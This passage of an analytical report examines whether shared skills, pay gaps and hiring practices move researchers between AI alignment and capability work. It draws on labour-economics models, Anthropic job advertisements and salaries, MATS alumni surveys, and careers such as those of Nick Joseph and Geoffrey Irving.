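Pay followed the same pattern. Among graduates, the correlation between pay before and after a change of occupation was 0.35 for the closest moves and almost zero for the most distant. Workers who lost their jobs and found similar work took a pay cut of about 12%, and the cut was nearly three times as large for those who had to move to a very different occupation. The published version of the study, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), attributes up to 52% of wage growth to skills tied to particular tasks.

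These results make it plausible that shared tasks influence where AI researchers go, but they can't show how strong the effect is inside a lab. With only 64 occupations in the classification, an alignment researcher and a pretraining engineer would probably belong to the same one, so a move between their jobs would not count as a change of occupation.

### Why overlap has no direction

Gathmann and Schönberg's formula gives the same distance between two occupations in either direction. In Lazear's model, the RL specialist who gains $20,000 by moving to capability work would lose $20,000 by moving back, and both figures shrink towards zero as the two jobs' skill weights converge. A mostly one-way flow of researchers therefore needs another cause, such as pay, vacancies, access to computing power or what people want to work on.

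Because capability research employs more people than safety research, movement between them can look one-way even when equal numbers move in each direction. Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers. Each year, 10% of each group change jobs, choosing new posts at random in proportion to the size of each group. Of the 10 safety researchers who change jobs, 9 go to capability work. Of the 90 capability researchers who change jobs, 9 go to safety. The flows are equal, but they amount to 9% of the safety researchers and 1% of the capability researchers. Those on a safety team would notice the departures and might conclude that their field was losing more people to capability work than it gained.

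Vacancies can also produce a real imbalance. If capability teams grow faster than safety teams, they have more posts to fill, and some of the people who fill them will come from safety. In Lazear's model, a worker who has to change jobs gets two offers instead of one when the market has many employers, and can take the closer match. An alignment researcher who loses a post may find few alignment jobs open and many capability jobs, and could end up in capability work without preferring it and without a raise.

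A worker who changes jobs may lack skills the new job needs, like a salesperson who becomes a professional negotiator, or have skills it doesn't use, like a negotiator who goes into sales. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, in *Skill mismatch and the costs of job displacement*, compared workers who had lost their jobs with similar workers who had not. Those who lacked skills for their new jobs returned fairly quickly to the earnings they would otherwise have had, while those whose old skills went unused earned permanently less. If the same is true in AI, researchers may lose less income in the long run by moving to jobs that require new skills than by moving to jobs that leave their existing skills unused.

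### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic wants candidates for its alignment science team to have significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research. It prefers candidates who also know language models and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is the general advertisement for the teams that use RL to improve coding, computer use and reasoning. The skills in the table below come from the version Anthropic (2026) published in July. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) describes a more specialised job, in which engineers design coding tasks, build automatic graders that measure code quality, and work out why a model has or hasn't improved.

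In the table, "expected" means qualities that make someone a good fit, and "preferred" means qualities that strong candidates may also have. The table leaves out attitudes, such as caring about AI's effects, which all three advertisements mention.

| Skill or experience | Alignment Science | General RL | Code RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Experimental AI research | Expected | Expected | Expected |
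| Large language models | Preferred | Preferred | Preferred |
| Reinforcement learning | Preferred | Preferred | Preferred |
| Kubernetes, software for managing jobs across many machines | Preferred | Preferred | Not listed |
| AI safety research | Expected | Not listed | Not listed |
| Published papers | Preferred | Explicitly unnecessary | Not listed |
| Machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch | Not listed | Expected | Preferred |
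| Designing or owning whole systems | Not listed | Expected | Expected |
| Sandboxes, sealed environments for running a model's code | Not listed | Preferred | Preferred |
| Distributed computing or training | Not listed | Preferred | Preferred |
| Low-level programming for speed | Not listed | Preferred | Preferred |

The alignment advertisement lists seven kinds of skill or experience. Five of them also appear in the general RL advertisement, where they make up half of the ten listed. The code RL advertisement shares four with the alignment one and adds a preference for people who know compilers or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program is correct.

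An alignment researcher who joins an RL team would therefore have a lot to learn about systems engineering but would leave fairly little of their expertise unused. An RL engineer who moves to alignment would have less to learn but would leave more of their expertise unused. If Neffke and colleagues' result applies here, the lists slightly favour moves towards capability work. But another reasonable grouping of the skills could give different totals, and the alignment team may use distributed computing without mentioning it.

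RL teams expect strong general engineers and prefer candidates with RL experience, but don't require it. An alignment researcher who has run RL experiments is a good candidate, but so are many software engineers who have never worked on safety. This is evidence against the idea that labs have to take people from their safety teams to staff RL. That idea is more plausible for roles that need experience with a lab's largest models, because few outsiders can get that experience.

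Each advertisement also gives the lab some freedom to decide what a new employee will do. Anthropic offers to match Code RL applicants to the area where they will have the most impact, and its alignment team looks for people who "pick up slack" outside their job descriptions. Both make it easier for an employee's work to change without a formal transfer.

Several other jobs serve both alignment and capability research. At Anthropic, the *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* builds the platform that measures models' capabilities and safety, and the *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* trains models to show better moral reasoning, honesty and character. Anthropic prefers engineers who train reward models to have experience with fine-tuning and RLHF. The post-training team, which produces the versions of Claude that customers use, is also hard to classify as only alignment or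 only capabilities. Anthropic describes the team's work as scaling and improving RLHF and "other alignment methodologies", with a direct effect on quality, safety and capabilities.

OpenAI's job titles show a similar mixture. Its careers page has listed 785 openings, including data scientist posts on safety and preparedness and eight posts in agent post-training. One of those eight, called Frontier Evals and Environments Research, combines evaluations and training environments in a single capability job, although titles can't show how much two jobs have in common.

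Advertisements are limited evidence because they describe the people a lab hopes to attract, who may differ from those it hires. Anthropic, for example, tells alignment applicants that they don't need every listed skill. The same words can describe different levels of skill. "Experience with reinforcement learning" might mean a few experiments on a small model or years of running large training jobs. Many transfers also happen without a public advertisement.

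### The pay gap opened quickly

In 2026 Anthropic's posted salaries were much higher for RL than for alignment.

| Job at Anthropic | Period | Posted annual salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Earlier version | $315,000–340,000 | $327,500 |
| RL (Horizons team) | Earlier version | $280,000–425,000 | $352,500 |
| Alignment Science | 2026 | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 |
| RL, general and coding | 2026 | $500,000–850,000 | $675,000 |
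| Production post-training | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 |

The earlier alignment figures come from a version of the advertisement that mentions Claude 4, released in May 2025. The earlier RL figures come from Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)*, which mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a recent model and so probably dates from a few months before. The midpoints then differed by $25,000, and the alignment range started higher. By March 2026 the RL range had risen to $500,000–850,000, while Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) still listed $350,000–500,000 at the end of June. The gap between the midpoints was now $250,000, and the lowest RL salary equalled the highest alignment salary.

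Anthropic asked for the same skills from general RL candidates in July 2026 as it had in the Horizons advertisement, but the midpoint of the salary range rose by 91%. The alignment midpoint rose by 30%, also with no change to the listed skills. The skills lists therefore don't explain the change in pay. RL pay most likely rose because RL skill became more valuable to labs as they put more computing power into RL, although Anthropic may also have begun hiring more senior people under the same description.

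By Becker's reasoning, a pay gap this large needs an explanation if the same people can do both jobs. Some alignment researchers probably can't, because they lack the systems engineering skills that RL teams want. Others may be willing to earn less for work they consider more important. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on who turned down RL offers, which posted salaries don't provide.

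The advertised skills stayed the same while the pay gap grew about tenfold, which makes a useful test possible. If alignment researchers began moving to RL teams more often after early 2026, higher pay would explain the increase better than skill overlap would. Overlap could still explain which researchers were able to take the offers.

Pay doesn't always differ between safety and capability jobs, however. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) listed the same salary range as alignment, and the job can involve responding to incidents at short notice, including at weekends. An alignment researcher who moved there would be taking one of the most similar jobs in the company, with no increase in the advertised range. If such moves are common, pay is unlikely to be the main reason for them. Ranges also vary within RL. Anthropic has advertised $350,000–850,000 for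 work on making models write fast code for AI chips, and the alignment range also starts at $350,000.

Posted salary ranges give only a rough idea of what people earn. They leave out company shares, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing lab, and one range can cover several levels of seniority. They also change for reasons that have little to do with the job. An older advertisement, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, listed the same skills but offered $280,000–600,000, with a maximum above the 2026 one. These figures also come from only one company. The pay gap would be different for a researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or for one choosing between a lab and a nonprofit or government institute.

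### Who gets the production jobs

Interviews with employers can provide information that job advertisements omit. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, an organisation that trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks, safety companies and government bodies. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and the resulting summary of impressions doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. MATS Research also has an interest in the subject because it raises money for its training programme.

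The interviews suggest that labs have separate technical safety jobs for researchers, who explore and test new ideas, and implementers, who put those ideas into production models. A change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the production model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, people can't study this trade-off outside a leading lab, and managing it takes senior software engineering skills that usually come from years in industry.

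Labs fill these implementation jobs largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems and standards, so the engineers who take them are moving towards safety work. This is some of the clearest evidence that shared skills lead people to move in both directions. Moves towards safety are easy to miss because an engineer who starts maintaining safeguards attracts less attention than a safety researcher who leaves to train a new model. The interviews include no figures, so we can't tell from them which kind of move is more common.

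Knowledge of one lab's systems is a firm-specific skill. It helps researchers move between alignment and capability work inside the company, in either direction, but is worth much less at a rival.

MATS Research found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked directly with a candidate, or hearing a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Credentials, interviews and even publications counted for less. This favours internal candidates, so two researchers with the same skills can have very different chances of moving.

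Few people entering safety work have experience with large production codebases. Employers want recruits who can navigate a large existing codebase, understand its infrastructure quickly and coordinate changes with other teams. A researcher who has only run short experiments with their own code may be good at alignment research and still struggle on a pretraining team. The overlap in skills may therefore be smaller than the advertisements suggest, particularly for junior staff.

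One proposal in the interviews was to give trainees access to shared computing clusters and large model codebases, so they could practise working as lab engineers do. This would help them get safety implementation jobs, which now mostly go to insiders, but it would also make them more useful to capability teams. In Becker's terms, this is general training, and a charity that pays for it can't ensure that safety teams get the benefit.

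Safety organisations also have trouble replacing the people they lose. MATS Research found that their main constraint is a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others, which persists even where money is available. When a senior alignment researcher moves to a capability team, junior researchers may lose their supervisor and the organisation may have to hire fewer juniors. A capability engineer who moves to safety makes up for that loss only if they can also choose good research questions and guide other people's work. Some larger organisations had supervisors available for new staff but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits, which management could change.

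### How AI coding changes the overlap

AI systems now write most of the code at leading labs, so engineering is a smaller part of researchers' own work. Some lab teams told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own.

Experienced engineers benefit most from coding agents because they notice when generated code is badly designed and tell the agent how to correct it. Junior engineers more often accept the code, which can leave tangled code that someone has to rewrite. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They expected demand to grow for people who can direct AI systems and have research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

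MATS Research calls researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda "iterators" and those who create new lines of research "connectors". At the end of 2025, employers still strongly preferred iterators. But most of the technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over day-to-day experimentation. The iterators' skills are also the ones that alignment and capability teams most clearly share.

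Gathmann and Schönberg's formula can show how this might change the overlap, using amounts of work instead of shares of workers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the two jobs consists of three parts engineering, which they share, and one part judgement, which is useful only in its own field. The distance between the jobs is then 0.1. If AI reduces the engineering to one part, the distance grows to 0.5, even though the kinds of task stay the same.

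The result depends on how much judgement the two fields share. The ability to notice that an experiment is badly designed, or that a surprising result comes from a bug, is useful in both. If half of the judgement in each job is common to both, the distance between the jobs still grows, but far less, from about 0.03 to 0.17. MATS Research describes research taste in general terms, most of which would apply just as well to a capability team. Knowing which safety failures matter most is much less transferable.

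AI coding also makes it easier for people who lack engineering skills to run experiments. A theorist who couldn't have built an RL experiment alone may now be able to have an agent build it, then concentrate on what the results mean. That could let more theorists do empirical alignment research, and perhaps capability research later. But the experience with junior engineers suggests that people who can't judge generated code may not notice when an experiment is wrong.

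The overlap between alignment and capability skills will probably narrow for researchers whose main strength is fast, reliable execution, because labs will need less of that from people in either field. It may well widen for senior researchers who can direct many AI agents and recognise a bad result. Alignment and capability teams would then compete for a smaller group of people, and each researcher's departure would matter more.

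## Surveys and counts of where safety researchers go

Salaries and skills lists help explain why an alignment researcher might switch to capability work, but they don't show how many do. Organisations that train safety researchers have published some counts. MATS, which also conducted the hiring interviews, runs a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller safety groups. MATS says 446 people had taken part when applications opened for its summer 2026 programme.

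### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) reported working or interning on AI capabilities.

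MATS originally reported a capability figure of 7% and listed five alumni in that category. It later found that two of the five had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the published statistics. Because the numbers are so small, excluding these four people cut the reported rate by four-fifths. Including the two late respondents would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it would still leave out several other alumni who answered late.

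The three remaining alumni described their jobs to MATS. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, and another was working on "alignment and pretraining" there. The third was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which may not be capability research. The two Anthropic jobs are good evidence that people trained for safety research can get jobs in pretraining, where the overlap with alignment work is weaker than in RL. But the descriptions don't cover what skills the two had before MATS, or whether they had worked on safety at Anthropic first.

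Another respondent was about to join an Anthropic team that trains models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. This person hoped to contribute to alignment, but also wanted experience in "frontier scaling lab engineering", career capital and savings. A safety job can therefore teach the skills needed for a later capability job, even to someone who doesn't plan to switch.

The survey mostly covers people early in their careers. A bachelor's or master's was the highest degree for 80% of respondents. The survey also predates the jump in Anthropic's advertised RL salaries, so it can't show how alumni responded to the higher pay.

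### A smaller group, five months later

MATS also surveyed researchers from an extension programme that ran from April to July 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of the 36 participants answered questions about their careers. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. The other three (17%) had not found jobs.

Most of the researchers had hoped to join a leading lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and did. One person did join a lab, in a technical job outside safety. This is what one would expect if labs have many more openings outside their safety teams, though a single case can't establish a pattern.

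In an earlier survey, taken at the end of the extension, at least 60% of respondents worried that they might not have enough technical experience. They mentioned that top labs require three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Employers likewise told MATS that new safety researchers are short of engineering experience. For people at this stage, missing skills may limit moves into capability work more than shared skills encourage them.

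### The 2025 survey and its puzzling figures

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses from MATS alumni. The results appear on a website that names no author or publisher, so the figures deserve more caution than those in a signed report. The site's overview, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), uses MATS's application records and mentors' evaluations, and recommends changes to MATS's next selection round. Its author therefore probably works for MATS or received the data from it.

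The table covers 106 respondents, because the analysis kept only cohorts with application data. Cohorts ending in .1 are extension programmes.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
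| 8.0 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

By these percentages, about 101 of the 106 people work at safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 must be in both columns. That would make sense if someone on Google DeepMind's safety team counts as working at both a safety organisation and a lab. Because of this overlap, the lab column can't be used to measure capability work.

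The written summary reports that 50–80% or more of respondents in each cohort work at a safety non-profit or company, while the table gives 83–100%. The summary may be lower because it excludes people at the large labs. Missing data can't explain the table's higher figures, because the analysis counts a blank answer as a "no", which lowers the percentages.

The results for cohort 5.1 are also hard to reconcile with the follow-up in late 2024, when MATS knew of only one person out of 18 who had joined a lab. In the 2025 table, all four respondents from that cohort have a lab affiliation. Some may have found lab jobs in the meantime, the category may include looser ties than employment, or the four who answered may have been unusually successful. According to the analysis, the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and its results should be treated as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

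Nearly a third of the people in the table belong to cohorts 8.0 and 8.1. The eighth programme took place around the time of the survey, so these respondents had little time to leave safety work. Alumni from 2023 are more informative about long-term careers, but cohort 4.0 has only ten respondents.

### MATS's figure of 80%

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In another announcement, MATS applies the figure only to people who graduated before 2025, which leaves out recent graduates.

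The later figure is close to the 78% from 2024, but it also includes security. The 2024 figure covered alignment and control, including independent research, among people who answered a survey. The similarity between the figures therefore doesn't establish that the proportion working in safety has stayed constant.

The remaining 20% could be working on capabilities, studying for a PhD, working in an unrelated industry or looking for a job. If, for illustration, half of them were in capability research, there would be one capability researcher for every eight alumni in safety or security. That would be a much larger flow than the 2024 survey recorded, though most alumni would still be in safety.

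MATS has said it was researching where each of its alumni ended up, since this information is usually public. That would reduce the gaps left by alumni who don't answer surveys. But a public profile often lists only a job title, and Anthropic's "Member of Technical Staff" can refer to someone on an alignment team or a pretraining team.

### The Anthropic Fellows programme

Anthropic runs a fellowship in which researchers spend four months on safety projects with mentors from the company. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. It has also helped others find safety jobs elsewhere.

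In an earlier advertisement, with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic reported that more than 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. Some people decline offers, and the two figures cover different cohorts, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that Anthropic has become less likely to hire its fellows.

Both figures are good evidence that the fellowship leads to jobs, but much weaker evidence about reassignment. The 35% includes only people who joined to work on safety, so it would leave out fellows whom Anthropic hired directly into capability research. It also records only what people did when they joined, so someone who started on an alignment team and moved to RL a year later would still count as a success for the programme.

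That later move may be easier than getting a capability job straight after the fellowship. Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, so they get little practice with Anthropic's internal systems before joining the company.

The fellowship now also recruits for work closer to capability research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine-learning systems and performance alongside AI safety and security. Separate results for each track would be valuable. If they showed many safety fellows taking jobs on the teams that recruit from the reinforcement learning track, that would be direct evidence that the company regards the two groups' skills as interchangeable.

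### How far the true rate could be from the measured one

The 2024 MATS survey is the easiest to examine because it has a known response rate. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in total, and about 85 did not answer. The share of all alumni in capability work is

share = f × r + (1 − f) × q

where f is the response rate, r is the share of respondents in capability work, and q is the share among those who did not respond. MATS measured f and r. Nobody knows q. If none of the 85 worked on capabilities, the overall share would be 0.6%. If all of them did, it would be 55%.

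Neither extreme is likely, but q could easily be higher than r. Someone who has left safety research may have lost interest in MATS, or may not want to tell a safety organisation about a job it might disapprove of. But safety researchers may also have reasons not to answer, such as being busy, so the direction of the bias is only a reasonable guess.

Classifying jobs is also a problem. MATS explained in a comment on its report that alumni on labs' safety teams generally chose "alignment/control", and some also chose "capabilities". A person who uses RLHF to improve a commercial model could honestly choose either or both.

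Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, doubts that anyone can cleanly separate safety research from capability research. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He argued that making AI models easier to steer also made them more useful, which gave companies a reason to build more capable ones. His argument concerns the effects of research, so a survey can still record which team someone works on and what result would count as success there.

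The assumed percentages in the table are invented, except in the first row, which uses the rate MATS measured for everyone. About 35 respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control. The last two rows assume that seven of them (20%) do applied alignment work that a stricter observer would call capability work.

| Assumption about respondents | Assumption about non-respondents | Capability share of all alumni |
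|---|---|---|
| One works on capabilities, as reported | 1.4% do, the same as respondents | 1.4% |
| One works on capabilities, as reported | 10% do | 6% |
| One works on capabilities, as reported | 20% do | 11% |
| Seven more count as capability staff | 1.4% do | 6% |
| Seven more count as capability staff | 20% do | 16% |

The last row counts eight respondents and 17 non-respondents as capability staff, or 25 of 157 people. This estimate is more than ten times the published one, and none of its assumptions is far-fetched. Reclassifying seven people has about the same effect as assuming that 10% of non-respondents work on capabilities, so even a perfect response rate would leave the estimate uncertain.

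Even under the least favourable assumptions in the table, 84% of alumni would be outside capability research. The surveys are good evidence that most respondents remain in safety research, at least for the first few years. They are a poor basis for precise claims about how few people leave, especially the 1.4% figure.

### Employment records and a more direct test

Employment records can cover people who don't answer surveys. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) cites data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, on the proportion of employees who stay at each AI lab for two years. Anthropic had the highest rate. These company-wide figures can't show whether safety researchers are staying in their jobs or moving to capability teams in the same company.

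Records of moves between companies also don't show whether a researcher changed from alignment to capability work. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic might go from one alignment team to another, or might change to capability work. Telling these apart requires knowing the person's team and main tasks before and after the move.

MATS is in a good position to run a better test, because it has unusually detailed information about people's skills before they start their careers in safety. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made around 120 offers. Language models scored applicants to the empirical research track on several abilities. According to the analysis of the 2025 survey, the technical score was

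technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS could keep separate scores for skills such as engineering and mathematics, and survey all applicants each year, including those it rejected, about their employer, team and tasks. If shared skills matter, people with high engineering scores should take capability jobs more often than people with the same overall scores who were stronger in mathematics. Asking about tasks every year would also catch internal transfers and gradual changes that employment records miss.

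The scores are an imperfect measure of skill. In three earlier cohorts, results on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated their work. MATS would also need to ask applicants about their career plans at the start, because Lazear's model implies that some may have learned engineering with a capability job in mind.

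## Careers of researchers who moved

Surveys record which job a researcher has, but rarely how they got it. Individual careers can show which skills someone took to the new job, who started the move, what reason they gave and what else might explain it. The best evidence is the researcher's own account, especially one written at the time. Several well-known stories are based instead on the recollections of Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021.

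### Nick Joseph and pretraining at Anthropic

Nick Joseph went from OpenAI's safety team to leading pretraining at Anthropic. In a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he traced his interest in AI to an internship at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. At the time, he was planning a PhD in economics and a career fighting global poverty. People he met there told him to worry about superintelligent AI, and after a few years of losing debates about it he decided to work in the field. He learned machine-learning research at Vicarious, a robotics company, where he spent years getting a robot to locate an object and drop it in a box. OpenAI turned him down twice for safety work before hiring him.

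His work on OpenAI's safety team was already close to capability research. He spent eight months there, mostly trying to understand how code models would progress. The safety argument for this work was that a model able to write code is a first step towards AI that improves itself. He also found training models on code "shockingly easy" after working in robotics. A capability team could have run much the same experiments for its own purposes.

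The leaders of the safety team then left OpenAI, most of them to start Anthropic, and Joseph followed because he shared their values. The new company had no code, so everyone built the infrastructure to train models. Joseph found his comparative advantage was making the models run faster, which gets more out of the same computing power. He later took over a pretraining team of five, and by the time of the interview he managed more than 40 people.

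Joseph brought engineering skill and experience of training models to his new job, and little of that was specific to alignment. He chose his employer, but his task depended largely on what a company starting from nothing needed. Loyalty to former colleagues may have mattered as much as skill. He had also wanted to try management for a while, and a growing pretraining team gave him the chance.

Joseph defends capability work by arguing that safety research depends on it. For example, one of Anthropic's safety teams found a way around models' safeguards that works only on models able to read very long prompts. He said this about three years after his move, in reply to a critic of jobs like his, so it is weak evidence of what he thought when he moved. He was sceptical, though, of another argument for such jobs, that people worried about safety should take them to build skills for later. He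 thought the field was so young that these people could contribute straight away.

His description of hiring weakens the idea that labs need safety researchers to staff pretraining. He guessed that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger in engineering than in research, and said experienced software engineers could learn the necessary machine learning very quickly. Anthropic also employed a "shockingly large number" of people from physics, many of whom had worked on theory for years and then spent some months learning to program well. Some alignment theorists could probably retrain as quickly. A lack of shared skills may therefore delay a move into capability work by months but not prevent it, at least for the people labs most want.

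Joseph also described a temporary transfer. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, his team ran into serious problems and had nobody free for one critical research project. During a company retreat, he asked for help from Ethan Perez, who led one of the safety teams. Perez and most of that safety team worked on the project for the next two weeks.

Nobody can retrain in two weeks, so the safety researchers must have had most of the necessary skills already. Higher pay or a better title is also an unlikely motive for a short loan between colleagues. The loan began with a manager's request, and Joseph took the team's willingness to help as a sign that they thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. They also already worked at Anthropic, and knowing its models and staff would have made them useful faster than equally skilled outsiders.

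### The alignment researchers on WebGPT

Alignment researchers moved from other projects to WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and RL specialist, was working on it by 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls Schulman arguing that it was an alignment project, roughly because models that could look things up would be more honest. Ngo names Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders as alignment-motivated researchers who joined, and infers that this argument persuaded them.

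Only Ngo gives that account of their motives, but a comment on the post offers some independent support for the part about the argument. In it, a former member of OpenAI's RL team recalls telling everyone involved that better honesty through web search was obviously a poor theory of how to have an impact. People were therefore making the argument at the time and didn't invent it after ChatGPT's success. The comment doesn't establish that the argument convinced any particular researcher.

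These researchers knew how to train models on human preferences, a skill that capability work also used. Wu, for instance, was a lead author on the InstructGPT paper. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher close to the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF, and ChatGPT lacked only the browsing, which was unreliable. If this account is right, people could have moved from an alignment project to the most successful AI product of its time without learning a new set of skills.

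The commenter's own career is a useful comparison. The commenter was on the RL team and presumably had similar skills, but worked on neither WebGPT nor ChatGPT. The commenter instead studied Goodharting, which happens when a system optimises a measure so hard that the measure stops tracking what people care about. The commenter remains confident that this research did not advance capabilities, but no longer endorses the original case for how it would help alignment. People with access to the same project thus made different choices and disagreed about whether it served safety. This comparison relies on one person, but most published stories of this kind have no comparison group.

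Hilton later left OpenAI for a small organisation working on alignment theory, as did Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF. Shared skills can't explain those moves, because theory makes little use of experience with large training runs. Another commenter on Ngo's post said the moves were hard to reconcile with the view that alignment researchers worked on RLHF and WebGPT because they wanted to do something that felt important. Ngo replied that a few years at a leading lab bring diminishing returns, so it isn't very surprising when people then leave. Both explanations are possible, and under either one these researchers were willing to leave valuable skills largely unused.

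Ngo's post needs some care as a source because readers have corrected it. He withdrew a claim that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, the regular gains that models make from more computing power, after a commenter pointed out that publication was delayed for about six months. Christiano also told Ngo that, contrary to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Both disputes are about what senior people wanted, which an observer can easily get wrong, so Ngo's memory of who worked on which project is probably more reliable than his explanation of why.

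### Geoffrey Irving, Gopher and Sparrow

Geoffrey Irving worked on RLHF at OpenAI and proposed debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. In a passage of Mallaby's book that Ngo quotes, Irving recalls struggling to get language models to obey instructions until the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". So his alignment work had given him a reason to want more capable models before he changed employer.

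Irving then joined DeepMind, which had paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models. The few people there who thought seriously about general AI mostly believed it would need a body, even a virtual one, and were training agents in simulated worlds. Mallaby credits Irving with shifting DeepMind toward language models. Irving argued that text already contains the knowledge of people who live in the physical world. He also knew, but could not openly say, that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2.

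According to Ngo, Irving and Jack Rae began work in 2020 on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over the scaling, and Irving then led Sparrow, a conversational model trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper presented it as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue agents. Ngo considers Sparrow important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said he had expected RLHF to fail because using RL "seemed too easy", but concluded that a real chatbot needs it.

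Irving brought DeepMind both expertise in RLHF and knowledge of what OpenAI had achieved. RLHF was an alignment skill that turned out to be necessary for a product, and his expertise in it explains his influence on Sparrow well. For Gopher, his knowledge of OpenAI's results may have mattered more. Anyone from OpenAI's language-model teams would have had that knowledge, whether or not they worked on safety, and it would have lost its value once OpenAI published. Skills shared by alignment and capability research therefore explain only part of his influence.

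Mallaby and Ngo both say that Irving pushed for this work himself, but his motives are less clear. Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing that safety research needed larger models, and that language models were a safer route to general AI than DeepMind's usual RL agents. Ngo doesn't recall who first made the second argument, so his account isn't enough to attribute it to Irving. Rivalry with OpenAI could also explain why DeepMind was receptive.

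Irving left in December 2023 to join what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In a statement about the move, which Ngo quotes, he said that safety work in labs improves safety but also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". This suggests that a researcher can leave capability-related work without first changing their mind about its overall effects.

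When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of the research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI*, written about two years after he started at the institute, he calls this "a bad take". Some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as experiments with full-scale RL or with complete access to the internals of the newest models. Researchers there can easily start to treat that work as the important part of the field, partly because of culture and some groupthink.

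His description suggests that skill overlap can influence careers even when people don't change jobs. People who can run RL on large models have the most to gain from a lab's resources, so they have a reason to stay where capability teams can also use their skills. While there, they may come to think that the best safety research needs those resources. Irving himself later left that setting. He plans to leave the institute for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research.

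### Aleksander Mądry and OpenAI's reasoning research

Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. OpenAI moved him to a new job in July 2024, and accounts differed over whether this was a promotion. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on the fundamentals of reasoning. Someone who had seen the announcement told the publication that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. CNBC, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* that the company had removed him. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

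Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Mądry was working on a "very important research project", according to Reuters (2024). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over the Preparedness team, and its leadership has since changed again. Verdict quotes Altman as saying their takeover was part of "unifying our safety work". Altman's two explanations could both be true, since OpenAI may have wanted Mądry on a new project and also wanted to change who ran Preparedness.

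These reports agree that OpenAI's leaders announced the move, but they don't establish whether Mądry asked for it. CNBC noted that the move came less than a week before Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. The letter is therefore unlikely to have caused the move, unless OpenAI knew it was coming.

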